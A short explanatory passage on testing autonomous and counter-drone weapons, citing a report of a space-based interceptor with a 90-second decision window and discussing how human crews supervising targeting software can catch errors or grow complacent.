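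Some weapons have no human baseline. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael, at his Senate hearing in May, also mentioned a space-based interceptor meant to catch a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. A crew would have little time to do more than confirm the computer's choice.

Most counter-drone weapons will have people supervising the software, so testers also have to measure how the two perform together. They may do better than either alone if the crew catches mistakes such as a misread flight path, but they may do worse than an alert crew firing by hand, because people who have watched a system work correctly for months tend to stop checking it.
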